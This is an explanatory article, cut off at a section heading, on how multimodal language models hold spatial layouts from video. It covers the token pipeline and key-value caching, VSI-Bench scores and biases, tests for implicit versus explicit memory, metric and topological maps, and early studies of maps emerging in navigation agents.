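# Implicit and explicit spatial memory in multimodal language models, and how to inspect it

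## How a multimodal language model takes in a space

A multimodal language model accepts images or video as well as text. After processing a short video of a room, it can often identify the chair nearest the door or estimate roughly how many metres separate the sofa from the television, without a floor plan. Unless the model is guessing from what rooms usually look like, it must have carried some information about the layout from the frames to the answer. That information is the model's spatial memory. It may be implicit, spread over numbers inside the network that no person can read as coordinates, or explicit, like a written list of objects and their positions.

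### From frames to an answer

A thirty-second phone video of a walk around a living room has 900 frames at thirty frames per second, but many models receive only a few of them. The software around the model samples, say, 32 frames at even intervals and resizes each one. A vision encoder, which is a neural network trained on images, divides each frame into small squares called patches and turns each patch into a vector, a list of numbers describing what the patch shows. A frame of 448 by 448 pixels with patches of 14 by 14 yields 1,024 patches. Many models merge neighbouring patches in groups of four, which leaves 256 vectors per frame. A second, small network, the projector, converts these vectors into visual tokens, which have the same format that the language model uses for words. The 32 frames produce 8,192 visual tokens, which form a single sequence with the text tokens of the question.

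Each token also carries a position marker. In many recent models, a visual token's marker gives its frame, row and column, which are positions in the picture, not in the room. A sofa that appears at the top left of frame 5 and at the bottom right of frame 20 therefore has two different sets of markers.

The language model itself is a stack of layers, often several dozen. Every layer takes one vector per token and puts out an updated one, which is the token's hidden state after that layer. Attention is the step that moves information between tokens. From its current hidden state, each token $i$ computes a query vector $q_i$, a key vector $k_i$ and a value vector $v_i$. The layer compares the query with the keys of the tokens up to that point and mixes their values according to how well they match:

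$$o_i=\sum_{j\le i} a_{ij}\,v_j,\qquad a_{ij}=\frac{\exp(q_i\cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_{m\le i}\exp(q_i\cdot k_m/\sqrt{d})}$$

Here $d$ is the length of the query and key vectors. The result $o_i$ feeds into the token's next hidden state, so the word "sofa" in the question can use information from the patches that show the sofa.

The sum runs only over tokens up to $i$, so in most of these models information flows only from earlier tokens to later ones (some relax this rule within a single image). When frame 20 reveals a table behind the sofa, the hidden states of frame 5 do not change, and the model can combine the two views only in tokens from frame 20 onward. If the question comes after the video, the model also processes every visual token without access to the question. *SpatialProbe* (Yang, Yin and colleagues, 2026), a study that uses linear probes (simple functions trained to read a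 property out of hidden states), tested whether a verbal description of a movement changes the hidden states of an object's image tokens. The description came before the image so that it could affect those tokens.

The model writes its answer one token at a time. To avoid reprocessing 8,192 visual tokens for every new word, it stores the keys and values of earlier tokens in a key-value cache, and each new token attends to the stored entries. A second question about the same room can use the same cache, without the model processing the pixels again. The model's weights, the numbers set during training, do not change during this process. They supply general knowledge, such as the tendency of sofas to face televisions. The model keeps its information about this particular room in the cache or in text it has already written.

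### What fits in the context window

The context window is the maximum number of tokens the model can handle at once. That limit covers the instructions, the video, the question and the answer so far. At 256 tokens per frame, half an hour of video at one frame per second comes to 460,800 tokens, more than many models accept. The usual remedy is to sample fewer frames, so the rest never enter the model. A system that watches a continuous stream may instead delete the oldest cache entries, merge similar tokens or save notes outside the model. Deletion removes a frame's own keys and values, but later tokens that attended to the frame before it was deleted may keep traces of it.

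Even in a video of a single room, frame sampling can leave out what a question asks about. *ReVSI* (Zhang et al., 2026) checked how many questions in VSI-Bench, a common test of spatial understanding from video, could still be answered from the frames a model receives, typically 16 to 64. The problem was worst below 32 frames, because some of the objects in the questions no longer appeared in any sampled frame. Questions about the order in which objects appear remained unreliable even at 64 frames, the minimum the paper recommends. When a model receives few frames, a wrong answer may therefore be no evidence of how well it understands space.

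### From a series of views to one layout

Each frame shows the room from the camera's position. An egocentric description locates things relative to the viewer, such as "the lamp is on my left", and stops being true when the viewer turns around. An allocentric description locates things relative to the environment, such as "the lamp is in the north-east corner", which is true for any viewer.

Confusing the camera's motion with the room's layout produces recognisable mistakes. *Thinking in Space* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2024), the paper that introduced VSI-Bench, describes one by Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model. The camera had panned right, from the edge of a bed to a wall with a window. The model answered that someone who had walked from the door to the bed must turn right to face the window, but the correct turn was left.

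Converting views into a layout is a standard problem in geometry. Take a pixel at position $(u,v)$ in frame $t$. If $z$ is the depth of the surface it shows, $K$ describes the camera's lens and sensor, and $R_t$ and $c_t$ are the camera's orientation and position, then the corresponding point in the room is

$$X = R_t\left(z\,K^{-1}(u,v,1)^{\top}\right)+c_t$$

The part in brackets gives the point's egocentric coordinates, measured relative to the camera. The rotation and the shift convert them to the allocentric frame.

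Depth is hard to recover from an image because a small object nearby and a large one far away can fill the same pixels. A moving camera helps, since near objects shift more than far ones, but a half-size room filmed along a half-size path would give the same video. Estimating distances in metres therefore requires outside knowledge, such as the camera's known motion or the usual size of familiar objects. Yang, Yang and colleagues give the example of a drinks can, which people know to be about 12 cm tall. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Evaluation of Multimodal LLMs on Spatial Intelligence*, found that OpenAI's GPT-5 used the same strategy in its written reasoning, where it typically identified the objects, recalled their usual dimensions and estimated from those.

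Models also have difficulty estimating camera motion. Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested ten recent models on geometric estimates, among other things, in *Are Frontier VLM Agents Ready to Be Robot Generalists?* GPT-6 Astra had the lowest average rotation error, about 17 degrees, and Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest translation error, about 106 cm. A 17-degree error in heading would misplace an object four metres away by about 1.2 metres, enough to move a chair to the wrong side of a table.

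Working out the layout also depends on recognising things seen earlier. If the armchair in frame 3 and the armchair in frame 27 are the same object, the map should contain one armchair, and the second sighting can help correct errors that have built up in between. Roboticists use the term "loop closure" for recognising that a path has returned to a place already visited. People find this hard too. In *KilometerVision* (2026), a benchmark of large-scale spaces, human participants often reported no loop where there was one, and two of the tested models outscored them on this task but on no other.

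A conventional mapping program carries out these steps one by one. A language model is trained to produce the right words, and nothing in its design requires it to follow the same steps. It might approximate the geometry, compute part of it, or produce the right words in some other way.

### The cognitive map

The psychologist Edward Tolman proposed the idea of a map inside the head in *Cognitive Maps in Rats and Men* (1948). In one experiment he described, rats learned a roundabout path to food. The experimenters then blocked that path and opened several new ones leading in different directions. The path the rats chose most often led close to where the food had been. Tolman concluded that they had learned the food's location as well as a sequence of turns. In *The Hippocampus as a Cognitive Map* (1978), John O'Keefe and Lynn Nadel placed the map in the hippocampus, drawing on the discovery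 of cells there that fire when a rat is in a particular spot. They argued that the map is allocentric, meaning that it represents places relative to the environment rather than to the animal.

Papers on language models use "cognitive map" both for an internal representation and for the grid of object positions that a model writes out on request, as Gemini 1.5 Pro did for Yang, Yang and colleagues. "Stated map" is a better name for the written grid, because a model could represent a layout well internally but write it out badly, or write out a plausible layout that it didn't use for its other answers.

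### VSI-Bench

VSI-Bench has eight tasks, with over 5,000 questions about 288 videos of real indoor scenes, including homes, offices, laboratories and factories. The videos come from three collections of 3D scans, which let Yang, Yang and colleagues generate most questions automatically from the recorded positions and sizes of objects. People wrote the route-planning questions.

| Task | What the model must give | Answer format |
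|---|---|---|
| Object count | Number of objects of one kind | Number |
| Absolute distance | Metres between two objects | Number |
| Object size | Longest dimension of an object | Number |
| Room size | Floor area | Number |
| Relative distance | Which candidate is nearest to a given object | Multiple choice |
| Relative direction | Where an object lies for someone standing at a second and facing a third | Multiple choice |
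| Route plan | The missing turns in a route | Multiple choice |
| Appearance order | The order in which objects first appear in the video | Multiple choice |

Multiple-choice answers are right or wrong. For numbers, that would be too harsh, since hardly anyone guesses a distance exactly, so the benchmark uses mean relative accuracy. With a true value $y$ and an answer $\hat y$,

$$\mathrm{MRA}=\frac{\text{number of } k \text{ from 1 to 10 with } |\hat y-y|<0.05\,k\,y}{10}$$

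The formula applies ten tolerances, from 5% up to 50%, and gives the share of them that the answer meets. If two objects are 4 m apart and the model answers 3.1 m, the error is 22.5%, which meets six of the ten tolerances and scores 0.6. An answer that is off by half or more scores 0.

On a sample of 400 questions, people averaged 79%. They scored between 94% and 100% on layout and order of appearance, and lost most of their points on measurement. Gemini 1.5 Pro, the best model of 2024, scored about 33 points lower than people. Yang, Yang and colleagues sorted its errors by hand and attributed around 71% to spatial reasoning, rather than to faults in recognising objects or following the question.

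The benchmark has faults. *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* (2025) describes a predictor trained on the questions and answers without the videos. It scored 43.0 on held-out questions, and 38.8 when the scenes were also new to it. Answer patterns alone can thus yield a score not far below Gemini 1.5 Pro's. Zhang and colleagues found that always answering "two" to object-counting questions scores 62%. They also found implausible heights for doors and windows, and objects that are plainly visible in the video but missing from the official annotations. Their repaired version, ReVSI, has new annotations for 381 scenes and separate question sets for different numbers of video frames. Commercial models did at least as well on ReVSI as on the original, while open models dropped by up to 40%.

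VSI-Bench still measures something that other tests don't. *A Statistical Audit of Physical-AI Benchmark Redundancy* (Navasardyan and Davtyan, 2026) compared 51 models on twelve benchmarks, and scores on the other eleven predicted only 42% of the variance in VSI-Bench scores.

### Where models stood in late 2026

GPT-5 averaged 55.0 on VSI-Bench in 2025, according to Cai and colleagues, compared with 79.2 for people. The gap was wider on the multiple-choice questions alone, where GPT-5 scored 36.3 and people 95.1 after scores were rescaled so that random guessing earns zero. Among the 51 models in Navasardyan and Davtyan's audit of August 2026, the mean score was 46.9 and the best was 69.5.

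The highest scores tend to come from smaller models with specialized training. An open model in *Scaling Spatial Intelligence with Multimodal Foundation Models* (2026) reached 68.8 after training on spatial data, and *SpatialSpeak* (2026) reports 73.0 for a model built on a 4-billion-parameter network. The latter score is six points below the human figure, but it doesn't show that the model understands space nearly as well as people do.

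Zhang and colleagues found that models fine-tuned on spatial questions improve much less on ReVSI than on VSI-Bench, which suggests that part of the VSI-Bench improvement comes from learning patterns specific to that benchmark.

General models score lower without help. *Space-X* (2026) reports 53.1 for Gemini 3.8 Flash, one of Google's faster models, and 66.4 for the same model inside an agent system that selects stretches of video and keeps records of objects and events across frames. The agent system raised the score for order of appearance from 59.2 to 87.3 and for relative direction from 52.7 to 67.2. The score for absolute distance rose only from 30.4 to 40.0, so better record-keeping helped much less with measurement. *From Reasoning Failures to Composable Video Spatial Intelligence* (2026) reports 60.9 for Gemini 3 Pro on the repaired questions of ReVSI.

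The best evidence on the strongest models comes from other tests. In *Hard Vision, Easy Vision* (Rasheed, Kurpath and colleagues, 2026), GPT-6 Astra scored 89.6 on 3D and multi-view reasoning, compared with 94.1 for people and 77.2 for the next-best model. The study included VSI-Bench but published only combined scores for each capability. Huang and colleagues used a different mix of spatial questions and found lower top scores. Gemini 4 Argon led with 71.6%, and GPT-6 Astra scored 69.4%.

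In November 2026 Yang, Yin and colleagues wrote that tasks on the configuration of a visible space, such as counting, distance and relations, "are approaching saturation". They based this on an earlier benchmark, not their own experiments, and the claim holds better for relations than for distances. In *Ropedia Xperience 2* (2026), which includes 500 spatial questions about 20 scenes, GPT-6 Astra correctly answered 92.8% of relative-position questions and 91.6% of depth questions, but only 27.4% of distance questions. Rasheed and colleagues found a similar split. Even the best general model had about 2.3 times the error of a specialist program when reconstructing a scene in 3D.

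The other weak spot is imagining changes. *Show, Don't Tell* (2026) reports that GPT-5.4 scored 61.0 on a broad set of spatial tasks, compared with 87.8 for people, and identifies carrying spatial relations from one viewpoint to another as a main bottleneck. GPT-6 Astra's multi-view score suggests that the newest models have narrowed this gap, but changes to objects remain difficult. Yang, Yin and colleagues tested models on 48 simulated tabletop tasks in which a robot arm had to move and turn objects, sometimes to judge whether two blocks would fit together. GPT-6 Astra completed 54.2% of the tasks, Gemini 3.1 Pro 25.0%, and the best open model 22.9%. Some of the failures were collisions or bad movements, but among the open models rotation was the weaker operation in 17 of 18 cases.

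## What makes a spatial memory implicit or explicit

Hidden states are clearly implicit memory and a list of coordinates is clearly explicit, but researchers disagree about many of the cases in between.

Papers disagree about which spatial memories are explicit. *JanusVLN* (Zeng, Qi and colleagues, 2025) counts saved video frames and maps written as text as explicit memory, and key-value caches as implicit. *Towards Interactive Video World Modeling* (2026), a survey of models that generate explorable video, classes saved frames as implicit and reserves "explicit" for 3D structures such as point clouds. *Mem3R* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) even applies "explicit" to a set of learned vectors that no person can read. In psychology, as *Position* (2026) summarises, explicit memory covers facts and events, while implicit memory includes skills such as riding a bicycle.

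### Five tests

Asking five separate questions about a record is clearer than arguing over whether to label it implicit or explicit. In a small example room, a chair stands at (0, 0), a table at (3, 0) and a lamp at (0, 4), with coordinates in metres. The chair is 3 m from the table and 4 m from the lamp, and the table and the lamp are 5 m apart.

If a record has a place index, a search can start from a location, say (3, 0), and find the table. A video has only a time index, so the same search must go through every frame. Writing coordinates into each entry doesn't create an index by itself. A common way to rank entries is to add up their scores for relevance, recency, importance and nearness. *What Spatial Memory Must Store* (2026), a study of memory for language-model agents, found that this could do worse than a plain search by meaning when the non-spatial scores had nothing to do with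 the target. Location helped when it was used to select the entries or when it dominated the ranking.

Does the record give its units? The pair (3, 0) could mean metres, paces or grid cells.

A spatial memory is more clearly explicit if a person can read it without training a decoder, a function fitted to turn the memory into positions. Needing a decoder weakens the evidence that the memory itself contains the layout, because a decoder trained on many rooms may supply part of the layout from what it learned about rooms in general.

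One sign that a spatial memory is explicit is that someone can edit one entry without changing the others. For example, changing the lamp's position to (0, 1) in a coordinate list leaves the chair and the table where they were.

Does the record outlast the images? To pass, it must survive the deletion of the frames and of their visual tokens.

### Five carriers

A model and the software around it can hold spatial information in five main places.

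| Carrier | Place index | Units | Readable without a decoder | One entry editable alone | Outlasts the images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | No | No | No | No | Yes, but they rarely concern this room |
| Hidden states and cache | No, the index is frame, row and column | No | No | No | Only as traces in later tokens |
| Compressed neural memory | At most through a trained query | No | No | No | Yes |
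| Map written as text | Depends on the format | Only if the writer adds them | Yes | Yes | Yes, while the text stays in context |
| External 3D store | Yes | Depends on how the scale was set | Positions yes, contents sometimes | Usually | Yes |

Mem3R, which reconstructs 3D scenes from streaming video, is an exception to the rule that weights hold nothing about the room in view. It includes a small network whose weights change with every frame. The network makes an initial estimate of the camera's pose, the rest of the system refines it, and an update then adjusts the weights to reduce the difference between the two estimates. The weights come to hold information about one particular camera path, though nobody can read it directly from them.

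Each hidden state or cache entry corresponds to one token. A lamp may fill patches in a dozen frames, and later tokens have already mixed in values from those patches. No single entry contains the lamp's position, so changing one vector would not change where the model represents the lamp. Software can still delete entries frame by frame. For example, JanusVLN, a navigation system for robots, keeps only the cache entries from the first 8 frames and the latest 48.

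Compressed neural memory replaces a growing history with a fixed number of vectors. Wei, Guo and colleagues (2026) built one for a video generator in *Geometry-Aware Implicit Memory for Video World Models*. An encoder turns past frames and their camera poses into the memory vectors. During training, a helper network receives the memory and one earlier camera pose. For each patch of that view, it predicts the features that a separate 3D model computes from the real frame. The loss is one minus the average cosine similarity between the predicted and actual features, so the memory has to carry geometry as well as appearance. Querying the memory by camera pose and patch is similar to looking up a place, but it works only through the helper, which the developers discard after training. The generator receives vectors that don't correspond to any particular frame, patch or place.

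A text map is easy to read and edit. Yang, Yang and colleagues had Gemini 1.5 Pro write its stated maps on a 10 by 10 grid covering the whole scene, with the centre of each object indexed by its category name. Such a map gives positions on the grid but not distances in metres. The format of a written record affects how useful it is. *Thinking on Maps* (2025) compared several ways for a model to store what it had seen while exploring a map. Raw dialogue took up a lot of space and gave the lowest accuracy, while an ordered list of the places visited took up less space and gave substantially higher accuracy.

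*eMEM* (Rasheed and Kabtoul, 2026) describes an external store for robots, a database outside the network that can be searched by meaning, place and time. Its spatial index, an R-tree, groups nearby entries so that a query about one area can skip the rest. The system averaged 80.8 on 988 test questions in simulated homes, 19 points above a baseline with ordinary text retrieval.

### Where the tests disagree

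A spatial memory can be explicit about where things are but implicit about what they are. For example, a voxel grid divides a room into small cubes, and each cube can store a feature vector from a vision encoder. VLMaps, one of the systems that *Spatial Memory by Agents, for Agents* (2026) lists, does something similar with a flat, top-down grid. A person can read the coordinates, which may be in metres, see that the cell at (3, 0) is occupied, and empty it. But they can't see that the cell holds a table. To find that out, they need a trained text encoder, which turns the word "table" into a vector to compare with the one in the cell.

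CLIP-Fields, another system in that list, trains a network that takes a coordinate and returns a feature vector. The coordinate input gives it a place index, but its contents are stored in the network's weights, so nobody can edit one location without changing others.

Saved frames with camera poses mix explicit and implicit properties differently. They are indexed by the camera's positions, not the furniture's. A person can view every frame without a decoder, but no frame gives the distance from the lamp to the table. Moving the lamp would mean editing every frame that shows it, and deleting the frames would delete the memory. VMem, a system covered in *Towards Interactive Video World Modeling*, adds an index of the scene itself. It stores surfels, small pieces of surface with 3D positions, and records which frames show each one, so a generator can find earlier pictures of a given spot.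 *From Generation to Simulation* (2026) describes this kind of memory as more economical than storing the whole scene densely in 3D.

A text map that the model writes and then ignores is a harder case, because it can pass all five tests and play no part in the answers. Only an experiment, such as editing the map and repeating the question, can establish whether the model uses it. Suppose a model writes the correct coordinates for the three objects and then answers that the table is nearer to the chair than the lamp is. If someone changes the lamp's entry to (0, 1) and asks again, a model that relies on the map should name the lamp. If it still names the table, the answer probably came from somewhere else, such as the frames.

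### Metric, similarity, ordinal and topological maps

Records also differ in how much geometry they preserve. A metric map gives the three distances between the chair, table and lamp as 3, 4 and 5 m. A similarity map is correct up to scale, so it gives the ratio 3:4:5 and the right angle at the chair, but not the room's actual size. An ordinal map only ranks the distances, with chair to table the shortest and table to lamp the longest.

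A topological map records only which objects are neighbours. One possible rule links two objects unless a third is closer to both of them than they are to each other. If a chair is 3 m from a table and 4 m from a lamp, and the table and lamp are 5 m apart, the rule links the chair to both but does not link the table to the lamp.

Doubling every length gives 6, 8 and 10 m, which makes the metric map wrong and leaves the other three unchanged. Rounding the coordinates to a grid with points 1 m apart moves nothing, because they are all whole numbers. Rounding to a grid with points 3 m apart moves the lamp from (0, 4) to (0, 3) and changes the distances to 3, 3 and about 4.2 m, so the table and the lamp are now equally far from the chair. Keeping only the neighbour links also loses the right angle, since the same links fit three objects in a straight line with the chair in the middle.

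| Kind of map | What it keeps | After doubling all lengths | After rounding to a 3 m grid | VSI-Bench questions that need it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metric | 3, 4 and 5 m | Wrong | Wrong | Absolute distance, object size, room size |
| Similarity | 3 : 4 : 5, right angle at the chair | Unchanged | Ratios wrong, right angle kept | Relative direction, turns in a route |
| Ordinal | Ranking of the distances | Unchanged | Two distances tie | Relative distance |
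| Topological | Table–chair–lamp | Unchanged | Unchanged | None alone, though it helps with routes |

Distances alone, even in metres, don't determine left and right. A mirror-image room with the lamp at (0, −4) has the same three distances, but for someone at the chair facing the table, the lamp is on the right instead of the left.

A square grid can distort a room's shape too. If a model stretches a 3 m by 4 m room to fill a 10 by 10 grid, the table is placed at (10, 0) and the lamp at (0, 10), so they are again equally far from the chair. A map stated on such a grid may preserve less than a similarity map does, even when every object is in the right cell.

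### Why video leaves the scale open

A half-size room filmed along a half-size path gives the same video because a camera records the direction from which light arrives, not how far it has travelled. For a point $X$ in the room, a camera at $c_t$ with orientation $R_t$ sees it in the direction of $R_t^{\top}(X-c_t)$. Now multiply every position in the room, and every position of the camera, by the same number $s$:

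$$R_t^{\top}(sX-s\,c_t)=s\,R_t^{\top}(X-c_t)$$

The vector is $s$ times as long but points the same way, so the point lands on the same pixel. This holds for every point in every frame, so more footage doesn't fix the scale. Calibrating the lens doesn't fix it either, because calibration gives each pixel's angle but no lengths. With an uncalibrated camera, the focal length is also unknown. Software can often estimate it from several views, but geometry alone can then recover at most a similarity map.

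Researchers often score the scale of a reconstruction separately. Liu and colleagues report that Mem3R's average relative depth error on 500-frame driving videos is 13.2% when depths are compared in real units and 11.3% when overall scale is ignored. They compared camera paths only after an alignment step that could also stretch or shrink the path, so a good path score is not evidence that the system correctly estimated how many metres the camera travelled.

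A familiar object can supply the missing length. Suppose a reconstruction puts the chair, table and lamp 1.5, 2 and 2.5 units apart and shows a door 1 unit high. If we assume the door is 2 m high, one unit is 2 m, and the distances are 3, 4 and 5 m. If the door is really 2.2 m high, every estimate is about 9% too short, but the ratios, angles and ranking are still right.

Some objects are better references for judging scale because their sizes vary less. Brown, Yang and colleagues report in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* that dishwashers in VSI-Bench's labels average 90.4 cm with a standard deviation of 3.4 cm, whereas radiators average 146 cm with a standard deviation of 110 cm.

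Gemini 1.5 Pro described using such rulers in some of the errors that Yang, Yang and colleagues examined. To estimate the distance from a sofa to a table, it counted about seven floor planks between them, assumed half a metre per plank and answered 3.5 m, although floor planks are usually much narrower. In another case it mistook a dresser for a 63 cm table, fitted a tablet computer eight times along the dresser and answered 200 cm. The model wrote these explanations after answering, so they may not describe how it reached the numbers.

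### From a correct answer to a remembered layout

It is tempting to conclude that a model which answers correctly must remember the layout. Spelled out, the argument has four premises:

1. The model answers questions about the room correctly, and more often than a guesser would.
2. It took the information it needed from the video, rather than from the wording of the questions or from general knowledge of rooms.
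3. It relied on a record it had already formed, rather than working out the answer afresh from the frames.
4. That record holds a layout, meaning positions that fit together, rather than separate facts about single views.

A benchmark score bears directly only on the first.

The second premise fails when a model guesses from what rooms are typically like. Dishwashers vary so little in size that a model can estimate the size of one well without seeing it. The usual check is a blind baseline, the model's score without the video. Yang, Yang and colleagues reported that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, scored 34.0 on VSI-Bench with the video, 29.3 with written captions of the frames and 14.5 blind. The video clearly helped, but always giving the most common answer for each task also scores 34.0.

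A model can also learn to guess better without seeing the videos, as Brown and colleagues' predictor did. They ran the same test with Qwen2-7B, a text-only language model, and training on other VSI-Bench questions raised its score from 24.7 to 42.7. The score rose more on numerical questions (24.0 to 46.0) than on multiple choice (25.5 to 39.1). These gains expose weaknesses in the benchmark, but ordinary models don't train on its answers.

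In a second experiment, closer to normal practice, Brown and colleagues fine-tuned LLaVA-Video-7B, an open video model, on 10,000 questions they generated from other rooms using VSI-Bench's templates. Its score rose by 20.4 points with the video (from 36.7 to 57.1) and by 18.8 points without it (from 25.9 to 44.7), so nearly all of the improvement was possible without the video.

They then removed 2,768 of the 5,130 questions, the ones easiest to guess from answer statistics. The fine-tuned model's blind score fell from 44.7 to 32.0, and its score with video fell from 57.1 to 48.7. The gap therefore widened from 12.4 to 16.7 points, whereas removing the same number of questions at random left it at 12.4 on average. The smaller benchmark, VSI-Bench-Debiased, still contains some shortcuts, and its mix of questions is different because the filters removed 86% of the medium-difficulty direction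 questions but only 2% of the easy ones.

Guessing doesn't fully explain models' scores on VSI-Bench. *Cambrian-S* (2025) compared models given many frames, one frame, captions or no visual input, and found that seeing the video mattered considerably more on VSI-Bench than on several other video benchmarks. *SpatialDuet* (2026), which combines two specialised models, beat a small Cambrian-S model by 6.9 points on its VSI-Bench test questions and by a similar amount on the debiased ones.

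Blind scores also depend on the prompt. *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan et al., 2026) left the images out of six general and medical benchmarks without telling the models. Four leading models kept 70–80% of their accuracy on average, and models often described images they had not been given. Accuracy dropped markedly when the prompt explicitly told models to guess. A blind test that tells the model the image is missing may therefore understate how well the model can do without it.

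In *ReVSI*, Zhang and colleagues asked models to count objects in videos of rooms after cutting every frame that showed the object, so the correct count was always zero. People were right every time, GPT-5.2 74.0% of the time and Gemini 3 Pro 62.3%. Six models fine-tuned for spatial questions were right between 0% and 8.1% of the time. The researchers also asked for object sizes with a black video. InternVL3.5-38B, an open model, still scored 48.6, compared with 70.2 on real videos, while Qwen3-VL-32B fell from 68.6 to 0.3. Qwen's drop shows that it can detect a blank video, but it might still rely on typical sizes when the video is real.

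The third premise fails if the model attends again to frames that are still in its cache. To answer how far the lamp is from the chair, a model could go back to a frame that shows both and estimate the distance, without ever having placed either object in a layout. Yang, Yang and colleagues gave this as a reason for letting people rewatch the videos in their human test. They also found that giving Gemini 1.5 Pro the same video twice raised its score from 48.8 to 50.9, so a single pass had not given the model everything it could use. The cache is a kind of memory that clearly contains views of the scene but may not contain a layout.

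Many questions can be answered from a single view. Zhang and colleagues point out that VSI-Bench includes many pairs of objects less than a metre apart, which often appear in the same frame. They left these pairs out of ReVSI.

Even a test that uses long videos may not require spatial memory. The Cambrian-S team introduced a recall test in which an object, such as a teddy bear, appears in four places during a video of up to four hours, and the model must put the places in order. *Solving Spatial Supersensing Without Spatial Supersensing* (Udandarao, Karthik and colleagues, 2025) describes a simple program for this test that has no language model and no representation of the rooms. The program processes each frame separately, keeps the four that best match the object's name, and compares them with the places in the answer options. It scored 98.3% on ten-minute videos, where Cambrian-S scored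 45.0%, and about 95% on videos of two and four hours.

Udandarao and colleagues also tested the fourth premise, that the record holds a single layout. They repeated ten-minute videos from a counting test up to five times each, so that the rooms came back but no new objects appeared. Cambrian-S's accuracy fell from 42% to 0%. Its counting method splits the video where the scene changes, counts the objects in each segment and combines the counts, so it treats a return to a room as a new room. A memory with one entry per chair would give the same total however often the camera came back. *Towards Spatial Supersensing in the Wild* (2026) describes a related failure in current models, which recognised places less reliably from a new viewpoint and seemed to match individual pictures instead of keeping one 3D scene.

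Another way to test for a single layout is to check whether the model's answers fit together. If it puts the table 3 m and the lamp 4 m from the chair, the table and lamp must be 1 to 7 m apart, so an answer of 9 m can't come from the same layout. If it also puts the table and lamp at right angles as seen from the chair, only 5 m fits. Accurate estimates made separately from different frames would also pass this check, so mistakes are more informative. If a model works from one map with the lamp in the wrong place, its wrong answers about the lamp should be consistent with one another.

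## How spatial layout is learned without being given a map

Training adjusts a multimodal language model's weights to improve its predictions, such as the next word of a text or the answer to a question about a picture. Other networks learn by predicting the next frame of a video or by choosing actions that earn a reward. None of these tasks requires the network to output a map. If a network forms an internal map anyway, it probably does so because the map improves its predictions or actions.

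### Why prediction can reward a layout, and why it need not

A walk through a square grid of streets can be written as text: junction ab, EAST, junction cd, NORTH, junction ef, WEST, junction gh, SOUTH. The next junction must be ab, because the four moves cancel out. A model could memorize this sequence of moves, but on an unlimited grid, 36 four-step walks and 853,776 twelve-step walks end where they began. Adding up the moves identifies the return to the start in every case. A model that does this, and keeps track of which junction name appeared at each position, has a map of the walk.

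Gornet and Thomson (2023), in *Automated construction of cognitive maps with visual predictive coding*, made the same argument for images. Let $I_k$ be the $k$-th image and $s_k$ the position and heading of the camera that took it. Then

$$P(I_{k+1}\mid I_0,\dots,I_k)=\int P(s_0,\dots,s_k\mid I_0,\dots,I_k)\,P(s_{k+1}\mid s_k)\,P(I_{k+1}\mid s_{k+1})\,ds_0\cdots ds_{k+1}$$

The first factor is the probability of each possible path, given the images so far. The second is the probability of each next position, and the third is the probability of each view from that position. A network that predicted this way would need to represent, in some form, its position and what is visible from each position, which together amount to a map.

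However, the equation only determines the right answer, and a network can reach or approximate that answer without learning the layout. A walker who turns straight back arrives at the previous junction, so a model can predict that junction's name by copying it from two places earlier in the text. In a video, consecutive frames usually look almost the same, so repeating the last frame is a good guess. Whether a model benefits from learning the layout depends on the data and the task.

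| | A layout helps | A simpler rule does as well |
|---|---|---|
| Routes | The path returns to known places by new routes | The path never returns, or only doubles back |
| Appearance | Different places look alike | Every view identifies its place |
| Environments | Each one is new | There is only one, and the network can memorise its routes |
| Target | A place or view many steps ahead | The next frame |

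Even perfect prediction doesn't require a metric map. A network has to distinguish two histories only if different things can follow them, and for many walks a topological map is enough.

### Early evidence: blind agents and a next-image predictor

Wijmans, Savva and colleagues (2023), in *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents*, trained simulated robots without cameras to reach a goal in 3D scans of real houses. At each step, the robot received the goal's coordinates and its own position and heading relative to the start. It could then move 25 cm forward, turn 10 degrees or stop, and it earned reward for getting closer to the goal and for reaching it. Nothing in the design resembled a map, and the robot's network was an LSTM, whose memory is a fixed-length list of numbers carried from step to step.

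The agent reached the goal 95.1% of the time in houses it had never visited. Without memory it almost never did, and its performance improved with longer memory, up to about 1,000 steps.

To find out what the memory contained, the researchers copied it into a second agent at the end of a trip, put that agent at the original start and gave it the same goal. Path efficiency, which compares the route with the shortest possible one and counts failures as zero, rose from 62.9% for the first agent to 85.0% for the second. Second agents that started with an empty memory scored 13 points lower than those with the copied memory, so part of the rise came from the second agent's own training. The copied memory was just as useful for the return trip from the goal to the start, so it is unlikely to be a simple recording of turns.

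Wijmans and colleagues also trained a decoder to draw a floor plan of the free space from the memory. The drawn plans overlapped the true ones by 32.5% on average, compared with 12.5% when the memory came from an untrained network led along the same path. The decoder supplied some of the plan itself. When an agent had walked along one wall, the decoder often drew a second wall parallel to it, as in a corridor. The memory was also selective, since decoders located the agent's past positions less accurately when those positions were on a detour.

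The same study also contains contrary evidence. An agent trained in a single house with fixed coordinates memorised the shortest paths, so it succeeded every time in that house but never in a new one. The researchers also found no convincing evidence that a map could be decoded from the memory of agents given a depth camera. They suspect that sight made easier solutions available. This matters for multimodal language models because they can see and, unlike the blind agents, rarely receive their own position as numbers.

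Gornet and Thomson trained a network to predict the next image in sequences recorded on walks through a Minecraft world of 40 by 65 blocks. For comparison, they trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses a single image and reconstructs it. A separate decoder then estimated the camera's position from each network's internal vectors. More than 80% of the errors were below 7.3 blocks for the predictor and below 13.1 blocks for the autoencoder.

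The clearest test used a ring of five rooms, two of them identical red ones. The autoencoder's vectors put both red rooms in the same place, while the predictor's vectors kept them apart, with an average decoder error of only 0.071 blocks. Distances between the predictor's vectors also correlated more strongly with distances in the ring (0.83 after a logarithmic fit, compared with 0.29 for the autoencoder).

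Gornet and Thomson's comparison doesn't establish their conclusion that prediction is necessary for recovering such a map. The predictor received a sequence of images and the autoencoder received one at a time, so the predictor's advantage may come from access to earlier images. Their proof has the same limit, since it shows that no function of a single image can distinguish two places that produce the same image. The network was also trained and tested in the same world, so much of its map may be stored in its weights. A multimodal language model, however, has to infer the layout of a room it wasn't trained on.

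Later work adds other training signals. The network in *Self-motion as a structural prior for coherent and robust formation* (2025) predicts its next relative position as well as the next image, so whatever layout it learns doesn't come from predicting images alone.

### Same architecture, different algorithms

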